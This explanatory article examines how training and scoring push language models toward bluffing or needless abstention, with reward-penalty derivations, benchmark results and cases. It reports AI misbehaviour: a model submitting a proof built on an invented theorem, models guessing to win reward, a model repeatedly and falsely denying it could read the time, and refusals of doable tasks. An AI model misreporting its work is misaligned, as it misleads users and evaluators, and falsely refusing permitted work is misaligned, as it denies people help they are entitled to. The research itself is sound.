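# Training language models not to give up on tasks they could partly solve, and what that does to honesty

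## Background: two ways to get a hard task wrong

Large language models often receive tasks near or beyond the limit of their ability, and they can go wrong in two ways. A model can present a wrong result as right, which is *overreach*, or bluffing. It can also decline a task that it could have solved in full or in useful part, which is *over-abstention*. Training against one failure tends to produce more of the other. Developers disagree about whether to reward a model for declining when failure is likely, for attempting the task regardless, or for attempting it and then reporting honestly how far it got.

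The choice is illustrated by a metric geometry problem that Larry Guth, a mathematician at MIT, contributed to First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that four systems tried the problem and that referees rejected all four submissions. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro submitted what looked like a finished proof, but it relied on a theorem attributed to an earlier paper by Guth. That paper contains no such theorem, and the invented statement was essentially the one the problem asked for. ProofCouncil, a harness (a program that calls existing models many times and combines their output), submitted an incomplete proof. The first half went beyond the existing literature. The second half reduced the main result to an inequality that ProofCouncil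 could not prove, and the text made clear that the main result remained unproved.

Both submissions received the lowest of four grades, although the referees' comments on them were very different. Both relied mainly on the same model, GPT-5.5 Pro. ProofCouncil's attempt cost $951, while ChatGPT's, which *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes as a single-query baseline, cost $10. The difference in candour therefore came from the surrounding program, the budget or chance, and not from the underlying model alone. Milder forms of the bluff were common across the batch. Referees repeatedly found that solutions explained routine steps in detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones.

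No system answered Guth's problem with "I can't". Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia did respond that way to some problems in First Proof's earlier batch of ten. Trinh, Mirrokni and colleagues (2026) count six of the ten as solved, by majority expert assessment. InfoQ (2026) reports that on the other four, Aletheia either returned "No solution found" or ran out of time. Its developers wanted this behaviour because they suspect that many researchers would trade some problem-solving power for greater accuracy. On Guth's problem, such a response would have spared the reader a false proof but also withheld the first half of ProofCouncil's argument.

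### Refusals on grounds of ability

Models decline requests for several reasons, and the word "refusal" covers all of them. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) divides the refusals in public training data into "cannot" and "should not" refusals. Most "should not" refusals are *safety refusals*, in which the model declines because fulfilling the request could cause harm. A "cannot" refusal concerns ability, as when a model declines to evaluate a complicated mathematical expression instead of making up a value, or declines to draw a picture because it produces only text. The groups can overlap. A text-only model asked for a pornographic image has both kinds of reason to decline.

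Some requests are impossible for anyone to answer as written. Ai2's *Broadening the scope of noncompliance* (2024) gives the example of asking when George Orwell wrote *Tom Sawyer*, where the right response is to correct the false premise. A request to fix a bug in a program, sent without the program, lacks information that skill cannot replace. von Recum and colleagues classify both cases as "cannot", but the fault lies in the request, and even a far more capable model should not answer either one directly. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), distinguishes faults in the request from limits of the model by assessing the query, the model's knowledge and human values separately. *AgentAbstain* (2026) adapts the same division to agents, which are models that act through software tools.

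Experiments do not always separate questions that nobody could answer from questions that are too hard for the model. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) tests the limits of model knowledge with pairs of questions such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote *Starlight Reverie*. The second novel does not exist, so nobody could name its author. A model is right to decline that question, but doing so is weak evidence that it would recognise when an answerable question is too hard for it.

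The dispute over giving up concerns harmless tasks that somebody could do, where the only doubt is whether a given model can. From here on, *abstention* means declining such a task for lack of knowledge or ability. Wen and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include safety refusals. Itai and colleagues and *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) both examine whether models distinguish the two kinds of refusal internally.

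### How training shapes the choice

In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers collect prompts with example responses and adjust the model to make those responses more probable. The model learns to copy how the examples handle tasks at the limit of its ability. If they contain confident answers to questions the model has no information about, it learns to answer confidently even when it has no basis for an answer. Wen and colleagues cite several papers which find that fine-tuning on material absent from the original training data makes fabrication more likely. If the examples contain "I don't know", the model learns to decline, sometimes on questions it could have answered.

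The hard part is deciding which response each question should get, because that depends on the model as well as the question. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, decided by sampling the model's answers. In the simplest of their methods, they asked the model each question ten times and counted the correct answers. If the share of correct answers reached a cut-off, they used one of them as the training response, and otherwise they used a fixed apology for not being able to answer.

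*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* trains a model on its own attempts instead of example responses. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic check accepts or rejects each result, and training makes the accepted attempts more likely. In the simplest version, an accepted result earns 1 and anything else earns 0. Suppose a model responds to one problem eight times, giving two right answers, five wrong answers and one "I can't solve this". The average reward is 0.25. Group relative policy optimisation, a common algorithm, subtracts that average from each reward, so (before any rescaling) the two right answers receive +0.75, while the abstention and the five wrong answers each receive −0.25.

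In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) argues that such training selects against declining across the whole training distribution. The arithmetic supports the slightly narrower claim that training favors attempting a task only when an attempt might succeed, because errors and abstentions earn the same reward. When all eight responses earn 0, none differs from the average, so the problem does not train the model either to attempt or to decline. Bluffing on hopeless tasks must then spread from tasks on which attempts sometimes succeeded. Ravikumar thinks it does, and points to an experiment in which training on school mathematics made models more likely to try to use tools they did not have.

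Common benchmarks create the same incentive. On MMLU, a four-choice test, a random guess scores 0.25 points on average and an abstention scores zero. A *three-outcome reward* changes this by ranking success above abstention and abstention above error. Attempting a task then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the probability of success is above a certain level, called the *attempt threshold*.

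### Honesty and calibration

Here, a model is *honest* when what it says about its knowledge, ability and work matches the facts. This differs from truthfulness, which Yang and colleagues define as agreement with facts about the world. A model can fail at a proof and still be honest about the failure, as ProofCouncil was in its submission. ChatGPT's submission misdescribed its argument and the source it relied on.

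Under this definition, needless refusals are failures of honesty as well as helpfulness. "I'm not able to do this" is a statement about ability, and it is false if the model could have done the task. It is not necessarily a lie, since the model may have misjudged itself. Some writers instead tie honesty to belief, so that an honest model "says what it thinks". Yang and colleagues start from that idea, but they cannot directly observe what a model knows, so they infer it from whether its answers are right.

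A model can also state a degree of confidence instead of a plain yes or no. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches actual success. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are right. A standard measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. In many of the methods that Wen and colleagues survey, the model abstains when its confidence falls below a set cut-off.

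Good calibration does not guarantee good decisions. A model that solves 70 of 100 tasks and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its reports are useless for picking out the 30 tasks it should decline.

### Counting the outcomes

Whether the model could have solved a task and whether it tried give four combinations.

| | The model attempts | The model declines |
|---|---|---|
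| **Solvable for this model** | Success, or an unlucky failure | Over-abstention |
| **Not solvable for this model** | Overreach, if it presents the result as right | Correct abstention |

Itai and colleagues measure the right-hand column with two rates. The abstention rate is how often the model abstains when it should, and the over-abstention rate is how often it abstains on answerable queries. Both are needed because a model that declines everything has a perfect abstention rate.

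ProofCouncil's submission does not fit the table well. The system attempted a task it could not finish, yet it did not overreach. The table has no separate cell for a *partial solution*, meaning work that falls short of the full task but is useful to the person who asked. Ravikumar likewise lists partial answers separately from abstention and leaves open how to score them.

The line between the rows also depends on how researchers define a solvable task. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may solve a task on one try and fail on the next. Researchers therefore tend to run each task several times and call it solvable if the success rate passes a cut-off, often 50%. Yang and colleagues required only 10% in their main run with the simplest method. A question that a model gets right three times in ten counts as known at a 10% cut-off and unknown at 50%,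 so the same "I don't know" would be over-abstention under the first and correct abstention under the second.

Averages hide much of this variation. *h1* (2026), a paper on automated theorem proving, reports success rates of 68.75% with one attempt and 79.73% with three on six problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. If every attempt had a 68.75% chance of success, three independent attempts would solve about 97% of the problems. The reported figure is much lower, which suggests that the system solved some problems almost every time and others seldom or never. A 50% cut-off would class the seldom-solved problems as unsolvable. That label is harder to justify when a checker can pick out the one attempt that works than when the user would have to find it unaided.

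Yang and colleagues avoid a sampling cut-off in their evaluation by comparing one model's answers before and after training. They define three scores:

- The **prudence score** covers questions that the model failed to answer correctly both before and after training, whether by error or by declining. It is the share of these that the model declines after training.
- The **over-conservativeness score** covers questions that the model answered correctly before training. It is the share of these that the model declines afterwards.
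- The **honesty score** is the average of prudence and (1 − over-conservativeness).

Take an invented set of 100 questions, and a model that never declined before training.

| Before training | Correct after | Wrong after | Declined after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 48 | 3 | 9 | 60 |
| Wrong | 4 | 12 | 24 | 40 |

Prudence is 24 / (12 + 24), or 66.7%. This excludes the four questions that the model newly gets right. Over-conservativeness is 9 / 60, or 15%. The 9 excludes the three answers that went from right to wrong, because Yang and colleagues treat such losses as forgetting, not dishonesty. The honesty score is the average of 66.7% and (100% − 15%), or 75.8%. These invented figures resemble their real results. On their main test set, fine-tuning raised prudence from 0 to between 48% and 68%, and over-conservativeness from 0 to between 10% and 16%.

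The combined honesty score is 50% both for a model that never declines, which scores 0 on prudence and over-conservativeness, and for a model that declines everything, which scores 100% on both. Because the combined score does not distinguish between these models, the two component scores need to appear beside it.

The scores also take little account of how a model qualifies its answers. A response that contains a phrase such as "I'm not able to" but then gives the right answer counts as a refusal in all three scores and as correct in a separate accuracy figure. A wrong answer given at 20% confidence receives the same penalty as one given with certainty.

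## The case for rewarding a model when it declines

Supporters of this view trace bluffing to the way developers score models. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess can gain points but not lose any, so training and selecting models by their scores teaches them to guess. Supporters propose penalizing errors more than abstentions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compared the models to students facing hard exam questions. They developed the argument in a *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

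Three chatbots gave wrong answers in November 2025 when asked what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude named an investment fund. None said that it didn't know or asked for context, so a user who saw only one of these answers would have had no sign that it was false. The user then has to check the answer, and accuracy scores don't include the time this takes. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) puts that time at anything from milliseconds for trivia to hours for a formal proof.

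### How scoring teaches guessing

A model can be expected to make some errors after pretraining, the stage at which it learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues prove that producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. This is difficult for facts such as birthdays, which, unlike spelling, don't follow patterns a model can learn. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model can avoid this bound by declining to answer, since the result covers only models whose probabilities still match their training text. Hallucination is therefore avoidable in principle, and later training determines whether a model declines questions it cannot answer.

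Accuracy scoring in that later training favors guessing over declining, however unsure the model is, because at least one possible answer always has some chance of earning a point. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten prominent benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even under WildBench's rubric, a fair response with factual errors gets 5 or 6 points out of 10 and one that does not help solve the problem gets 3 or 4, so an honest "I don't know" could score below a partly invented answer.

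A comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, shows that accuracy scores can leave out a lot. Kalai and colleagues gave each model the questions alone, and again with an instruction that only correct answers would earn credit.

| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
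| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without an instruction to guess, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but made nearly four times as many errors. Deducting even a tenth of a point per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead. GPT-5-mini also came out ahead with the instruction to guess, so its lower accuracy came from declining more often rather than from knowing less. Declining was sensible, since guessing added about 62 attempts per hundred questions but fewer than six correct answers.

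The same incentive can discourage developers from fixing the problem. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple safeguard on four frontier models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined if they did not. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. But its average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28 under scoring that deducted one point per error.

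OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, calls for changes to the main benchmarks because a few extra tests of uncertainty would not outweigh them. In a talk on the work, Vempala, one of the four authors, said developers should also penalise errors more than "I don't know" during training.

### Deriving the attempt threshold

How large the penalty is determines when a model should try. Let p be the probability that the model gets a task right. A correct result earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and an error costs λ (lambda), a number that the developer chooses. The expected reward for an attempt is

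p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = (1 + λ)p − λ.

An abstention always earns 0, so attempting pays only when this expression is above zero, which means

p > λ / (1 + λ).

The right-hand side is the attempt threshold. When λ = 0, the threshold is zero, so the model should always attempt the task. It rises to 50% when λ = 1 and 90% when λ = 9.

If a model solves a task 80% of the time and the penalty for failure is λ = 1, an attempt earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, so the model should try. At λ = 9, an attempt earns 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, so the model should decline, although it would usually have been right. A researcher who calls a task solvable at a 50% success rate would count that refusal as over-abstention, even though declining has the higher expected reward.

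Developers can get the same result by rewarding abstention instead of penalising errors. Suppose a correct result earns 1, an abstention c and an error 0. An attempt then earns p on average, so the attempt threshold is c. Subtracting c from all three rewards leaves 1 − c, 0 and −c, and dividing these by 1 − c gives 1, 0 and −c/(1 − c), which is the penalty scheme with λ = c/(1 − c). The two schemes are equivalent because neither step changes which choice has the higher expected reward. Kalai and colleagues prefer the abstention reward for written instructions because it is easier to follow. Someone told that declining earns 75% credit can see at once that they should answer only if they are more than 75% confident.

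*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses a third version, in which a correct answer earns 1, an error earns −1, and an abstention earns an adjustable amount r. The threshold for answering is then (1 + r)/2. The three versions compare as follows.

| Attempt threshold | λ, with rewards 1, 0, −λ | c, with rewards 1, c, 0 | r, with rewards 1, r, −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
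| 0% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

In the earlier example, the eight responses to one problem included two right answers, five wrong answers and one abstention. With λ = 1, the average reward is −0.375. After the algorithm subtracts that average, each right answer receives +1.375, the abstention +0.375 and each wrong answer −0.625, so training now makes the abstention more likely. With five right answers and two wrong ones, the average would be +0.375, the abstention would receive −0.375, and training would make it less likely. *TruthRL* (2025) uses these same rewards (1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer) because a reward with only two values cannot distinguish an abstention from a hallucination.

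The derivation assumes that the model knows p. It also describes the best policy, which training may not reach. Mohamadi and colleagues acknowledge this about their own method.

### Stating the penalty in the prompt

If a model can reason about stakes, a developer might tell it the penalty for an error. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this with 11 frontier models from 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's R1. The prompts offered 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducted 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for an error. With a 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure.

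Models almost never abstained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at any penalty. On 1,273 medical exam questions from MedQA, no model abstained, although error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. In one transcript, with 5 points at stake, DeepSeek-V3 noted that a word problem about two salaries lacked a necessary fact, wrote that "I don't know" was the safest response, and then submitted a wrong figure.

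The models did respond to penalties on GPQA, a harder set of graduate science questions. GPT-4o declined 4.9% of these questions when no penalty was stated and 20.8% when the penalty for an error was 100 points. The finding that frontier models almost never abstain therefore holds for two of the three tests. Mohamadi and colleagues attribute the low abstention rates to reinforcement learning that rewarded any answer over none. The evidence they cite includes AbstentionBench, a benchmark of questions that a model should decline.

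Newer models have since replaced these 11, so the result describes models from 2024 and 2025. In their February 2026 experiment, Kalai and colleagues also told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the scoring rule. With one exception, abstention rose each time the stated threshold rose. Yet when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. The two experiments used different questions, so comparing them doesn't directly measure progress. The models in the later one did adjust to a stated penalty, but by too little.

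### Reinforced Hesitation

Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that the penalty must be applied during training. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, is ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, except that the model receives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −λ for a wrong answer.

They tested it first on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which five to seven people make statements. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which. They used 80,000 puzzles for training and 10,000 for testing. About a third were hard, with nested conditions such as "if A is a knave if and only if B is a knave, then…", but they did not give the model the difficulty labels. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, separately with λ at 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20, keeping other settings nearly identical. The prompt explicitly allowed the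 model to answer "I don't know".

The λ = 0 model answered almost everything and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. At λ = 1, the model declined about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones, and errors fell below 2%. Correct answers also fell, from about 84% of all puzzles to 77.5%. The λ = 10 model was right more than 99% of the time when it answered, but it declined over 95% of the hard puzzles. Partway through training it also declined 97% of the easy ones, though this later fell to about 10%. At λ = 20 the model declined everything. *KARL* (2026) and *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) also describe this collapse.

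The difference between hard and easy puzzles is good evidence that the λ = 1 model declined selectively, but weaker evidence that it declined only puzzles it could not solve. When the researchers gave the same model the declined puzzles again, up to 64 tries in all, correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5% and abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. Roughly four in five of the abstentions that turned into answers were therefore replaced by correct ones. Declining may still have been reasonable on the first try, because the model declines after working on the puzzle, and a stalled attempt may have little chance of success. But "I can't solve this" would usually have been false as a statement about the model's ability.

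Higher penalties produced clearer losses. The λ = 0 model solved one puzzle in 87.5% of its attempts, while the λ = 10 model declined it every time. Since the threshold at λ = 10 is about 91%, declining that puzzle earns more expected reward than answering if the two models are equally able. The λ = 0 model solved another puzzle every time, while the λ = 10 model declined it in 72% of attempts. On the same assumption, those refusals did not earn more than answering would have. The researchers chose these puzzles as extreme examples, so they don't show how often such losses occur.

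The method might work unusually well on puzzles with a strict logical form, so the team repeated the experiment with a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. Each model attempted 2,538 problems 16 times.

| Penalty λ in training | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% |
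| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% |

Going from no penalty to λ = 1 removed nearly half the errors and reduced correct answers by less than one percentage point, which is the strongest evidence for the view. Going from λ = 5 to λ = 10 removed only 2.5 points of errors but 19 points of correct answers. Jha and colleagues found similar results on medical questions and MATH, where moderate abstention rewards reduced errors without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

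A developer could instead train a model to state its confidence and discard answers below the threshold. If the stated confidence were perfectly calibrated, this would produce the same decisions as Reinforced Hesitation. Mohamadi and colleagues compared the two on MATH and found little difference at λ = 1. At λ = 10, both gave wrong answers on under 3% of attempts, but the confidence-based model gave correct answers on only 42.7%, against 62.9% for Reinforced Hesitation. Many of its correct answers were discarded because their stated confidence was below the 91% threshold. Training the decision directly avoided that loss, but it requires the developer to fix the penalty in advance.

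Supporters also argue that when a model declines a problem, another model or a person can take it over. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each MATH problem to the λ = 10 model first and, whenever a model declined, passed it to the model with the next lower penalty. This chain solved 90.0% of the problems with an average of 1.58 queries per problem. Taking the majority answer from 16 runs of the λ = 0 model solved 91.1% but used about ten times as many queries. Much of the chain's gain in correct answers came from less cautious models attempting problems that the cautious ones had declined, and errors rose back to 10.0% by the end of the chain.

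### Who chooses the penalty

The threshold can be calculated from the penalty for a wrong answer, but setting the penalty requires a value judgement about how bad an error is compared with an abstention, and the answer differs by user and field. Kalai and colleagues call the true value of a response "context specific and subjective". They observe that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift. They also note that OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't specify by how much. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest λ = 1 for homework help and λ = 100 for medical diagnosis, which put the threshold at 50% and 99% respectively, but a single model serves both kinds of user.

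A fixed penalty for wrong answers implicitly sets, for everyone, how confident a model must be before it answers. *TIAR* (2026) objects that rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer set this threshold at 50%, however hard the training questions are. It instead adjusts the abstention reward to the success rate on each question, from 1 when every attempt fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds. This strengthens the training signal on very easy and very hard questions. But at a 50% success rate, abstaining and attempting both still earn 0 on average, so the threshold does not move and the method leaves open how heavily to penalize errors.

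Kalai and colleagues answer the objection with what they call open rubrics, which state the scoring rule beside the question. Developers don't have to guess how much each error matters, and they can test whether a model answers freely when errors carry no penalty and holds back when the penalty is high. Whoever writes the prompt chooses the penalty. They concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A company that deploys a model for one purpose could state one for its users, but a general chatbot would still need a default.

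Mohamadi and colleagues instead offer deployers a set of models, each trained with a different penalty. On the logic puzzles, the λ = 0 model averaged 0.84 points when errors carried no penalty and −2.36 when each lost 20 points, while the λ = 10 model still averaged 0.56 under the 20-point penalty. A single model that adapts to a stated penalty would be more convenient, and the team tried to train one on MATH by putting a randomly chosen λ in each prompt. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points as the stated penalty increased, compared with 34 across the separate models. A model trained at the average penalty of 3.6 did slightly better. For now, letting deployers choose the penalty mostly means training several models.

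*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) suggests a more concrete way to set the number. Its abstention reward is the value of what happens after the model stops, such as handing the task to another system. If a stronger model would take over and solve 80% of the declined tasks, c could be 0.8 minus the cost of using the stronger model. If nobody would take over, abstaining is worth much less, so the attempt threshold should fall.

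None of these replies covers work that is only partly right. Kalai and colleagues describe their division into correct, incorrect and abstaining responses as deliberately simple, and would like future scoring to handle hedged answers such as "I would guess". ProofCouncil's half-finished proof, in which the gap is openly acknowledged, would have to count as either an error or an abstention. Whatever the value of λ, this reward does not encourage a model to produce the sound first half of a proof it cannot finish.

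## The case for training a model to attempt

One reason to train models to attempt harmless tasks, even when they may well fail, is that an attempt can produce a partial result, such as the sound first half of a proof. A false "I can't" also misinforms the user and hides the model's real ability from anyone who tests it. When results are easy to check, declining to try saves little effort.

### False claims of inability

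A model that says "I can't" about a task it can do is making a false statement about itself, so training it to attempt such tasks makes it more honest. In *Ignava Negatio* (Latin for "slothful denial"), Hurst (2026) treats this false denial of an ability as the reverse of hallucination, in which a model claims something untrue.

Penalties for errors can make false denials of ability more common, because a large enough penalty makes declining score better than attempting, even on tasks the model would usually get right. On those tasks, "I can't" poorly describes the model's ability. A developer could fix this by having the model say "I'm not sure enough to answer" instead, which can still be true. The honesty argument therefore counts against false denials, not against every refusal. Hurst suggests prompts that make a model distinguish "I have checked and cannot" from "I have not checked".

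Hurst documents six false denials by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, all from the first ten days of January 2026. In each case a user asked about the time, and the model replied that it had no access to a clock. Yet its instructions said it could run commands on a Linux computer, where "date" prints the time. In at least four cases the model ran the command successfully once the user objected. After the first two denials, the user stored a standing instruction to check the available tools before claiming inability, but the denials continued, including one while the user and the model were revising the paper about the problem.

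In these cases, the model was most likely wrong about what it could do. It could run the command, so inability doesn't explain the denials. It probably wasn't saving effort either, since the command is shorter than the denial, and in one case the model searched the web before giving up. Hurst suggests, only as a hypothesis, that the model repeated "I don't have real-time access", which is true of many language models, without checking whether it applied. The cases show that a false denial can persist after correction, but they involve only one user, one model and one kind of request, so they don't show how common the problem is.

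Goedecke, in *The refusal problem in large language models*, describes how OpenAI's GPT-4o responded when asked to print the French word for every integer from 0 to 1,000, with the number of letters in each. It replied that this was too much output, or gave only a sample. Yet it readily did ten or twenty numbers at a time, and a user could get the whole list in blocks of twenty by replying "continue" about fifty times. It would also write a program that produced the list.

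GPT-4o could do every part of the task, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain this refusal. Goedecke's preferred explanation is that the model imitates a person, who would also balk at counting to a thousand. The training data may also have contained few long, repetitive outputs, or human raters may have marked them down. Each explanation describes a learned tendency to stop short, which is all that "unwillingness to spend effort" has to mean here.

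Goedecke rejects the objection that models lose accuracy over long outputs, because the prompt "continue" gives no help with the reasoning. That is a fair reply for a list where no line depends on the one before, but Goedecke gives no error counts for the finished list. The case is also an anecdote about a model that OpenAI has long since replaced. Goedecke expected developers to solve the problem within months, because coding agents often need to produce repetitive text.

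Mohamadi and colleagues' work on logic puzzles provides stronger evidence, because they controlled the training and could check every answer. Their penalty for errors had taught the model to stop on puzzles it could often solve with another try.

### What a refusal withholds

A user can check a wrong answer for errors, but a refusal leaves them with only the model's claim that it couldn't do the task. Hurst's user knew that the model could run commands, so they challenged its denial. Someone who didn't know this would have had little reason to doubt the denial and would not have learned that the model could help.

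A model that refuses too often can withhold correct answers to a large share of questions. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, cite a result for Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on the benchmark HalluLens. On one set of factual questions, it had the lowest hallucination rate of the models tested when only attempted answers were counted, but it refused 56.77% of the answerable questions. Some of these refusals may have been accurate, because a question can have an answer that the model doesn't know. But the hallucination rate doesn't show how many correct answers the model withheld.

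When a model refuses a task, the user also loses any partial solution it could have produced. A program that passes nine of its ten tests may need only a small repair, and a mathematician could build on the first half of ProofCouncil's unfinished proof. A partial solution is useful only if the reader can tell which part is sound. If ProofCouncil had presented the whole argument as proved, a reader would have had to find the gap before using any of it.

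### When checking is cheap

The case for attempting is strongest when a user can quickly find out whether the result is right. Let p be the probability of success, V the time that a correct result saves, and k the time it takes to check. The check catches a share d of wrong results, and each one that it misses costs L. Leaving aside the cost of running the model, the expected benefit of an attempt is

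pV − k − (1 − p)(1 − d)L.

Suppose a programmer needs a function that would take an hour to write by hand, and the tests take a minute to run. The model succeeds 20% of the time. If the tests catch every error, an attempt saves 12 minutes of writing on average and takes one minute to test, for a net gain of 11 minutes. A refusal saves no time, so the model should try even though it will usually fail.

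Suppose the tests miss 5% of wrong results and each missed bug wastes ten hours. Missed bugs would waste an average of 24 minutes per attempt (0.8 × 0.05 × 600), which turns the gain of 11 minutes into a loss of 13. In this example, the tests have to catch about 98% of errors for an attempt to break even. Having tests supports the case for attempting a coding task only if the tests are good, and an agent that keeps trying may find a way to pass them without doing the task.

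A reliable check also makes repeated attempts worthwhile. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one solution, which the check can then identify. A model trained to decline below a 50% chance of success would not try the problem at all. Attempts at the same problem are rarely fully independent, as the theorem-proving results in *h1* suggest, so the real gain is usually smaller.

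The argument is much weaker when errors are hard to see. The referee who exposed the invented theorem in ChatGPT's proof had to be able to check the cited paper. A user who asks what an unfamiliar acronym means may have no way to check the answer. Some actions also can't be undone. If an agent pays the wrong supplier or deletes the wrong records, a later check will reveal the mistake but won't reverse it. In such cases, stopping to ask for help can be better than making an attempt that would probably succeed.

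### Refusals and capability tests

Many tests score a refusal as a failure, so a low score can mean that the model lacked the ability or that it didn't try. Suppose a model declines 40 of 100 tasks and solves 30 of the other 60, for a score of 30%. If it could also have solved 15 of the tasks it declined, its real ability is 45%, and a developer who relies on the score will underestimate the model.

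On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini gave about a quarter fewer correct answers in the plain test than when it was told to guess, although some of the extra ones may have been lucky guesses. An evaluator can close much of this gap by telling the model to attempt every question, without retraining the model that users get. That won't always work, since the standing instruction in Hurst's cases didn't stop the false denials.

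Goedecke argues that an Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, mistook refusal for inability. The paper reported that models failed at puzzles once the solutions exceeded a certain number of steps. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between pegs. With ten disks, this takes at least 1,023 moves. Goedecke says the models refused to write out hundreds of repetitive lines.

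Inability may still explain some of the failures. Unlike the lines of the French list, each move in the puzzle depends on the moves before it, so one mistake can spoil the solution. A model that got each move right 99.9% of the time would complete 1,023 moves without error only about 36% of the time. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to count responses that stop early separately from those that contain a wrong move.

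Developers may also overlook false claims of inability because they test for other kinds of refusal. von Recum and colleagues found that existing taxonomies and test sets often cover only "should not" refusals. A developer who relied on them could see safety refusals fall without noticing that the model says "I can't" more often.

### How users react to refusals and hedging

The commercial argument for attempting is that users would leave an assistant that often said it didn't know. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) proposes that models should express their uncertainty faithfully, but it raises the commercial objection that users may prefer decisive answers and that constant hedging may slow them down or look like incompetence, especially in fast work such as coding.

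Data from Chatbot Arena support the claim about preferences. Visitors see two models' responses to the same prompt and pick the better one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. Using a classifier, Pasch identified 3,202 refusals for lack of ability or information, and 5,730 responses that stated such a limitation but attempted the task anyway. In an example of the second kind, the model says it can't be sure of Real Madrid's next line-up and then suggests one from past matches.

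| Response | Win | Loss | Tie | Win against a plain answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Attempt with a stated limitation | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Refusal for lack of ability or information | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |

Pasch estimates that a refusal lowers a response's chance of winning by 21 percentage points and a stated limitation lowers it by 10, after adjusting for the models involved and the length and wording of the responses. Users penalised a qualified attempt about half as much as a refusal. However, visitors to the site are self-selected, and many of the refusals were truthful. A model without live data is right to decline to give the current gold price. The votes measure what people liked, not whether the winning answers were correct.

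Nahar and colleagues controlled for correctness in an experiment with 599 participants. Each participant rated 18 responses, which included correct answers, hallucinations and, in four of the five groups, refusals. Depending on the group, refusals were rare or frequent and came with or without an explanation. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then with hallucinations, and least with refusals, although they rated the hallucinations as less accurate than the correct answers. Explanations raised satisfaction with refusals only when refusals were rare.

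Participants also rated the other answers of the system that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of a system that never did. This weakens the argument that users will learn to trust a model more because it sometimes declines. But the researchers supplied the questions, so participants were not harmed by false answers, and someone who had acted on one might have preferred a refusal.

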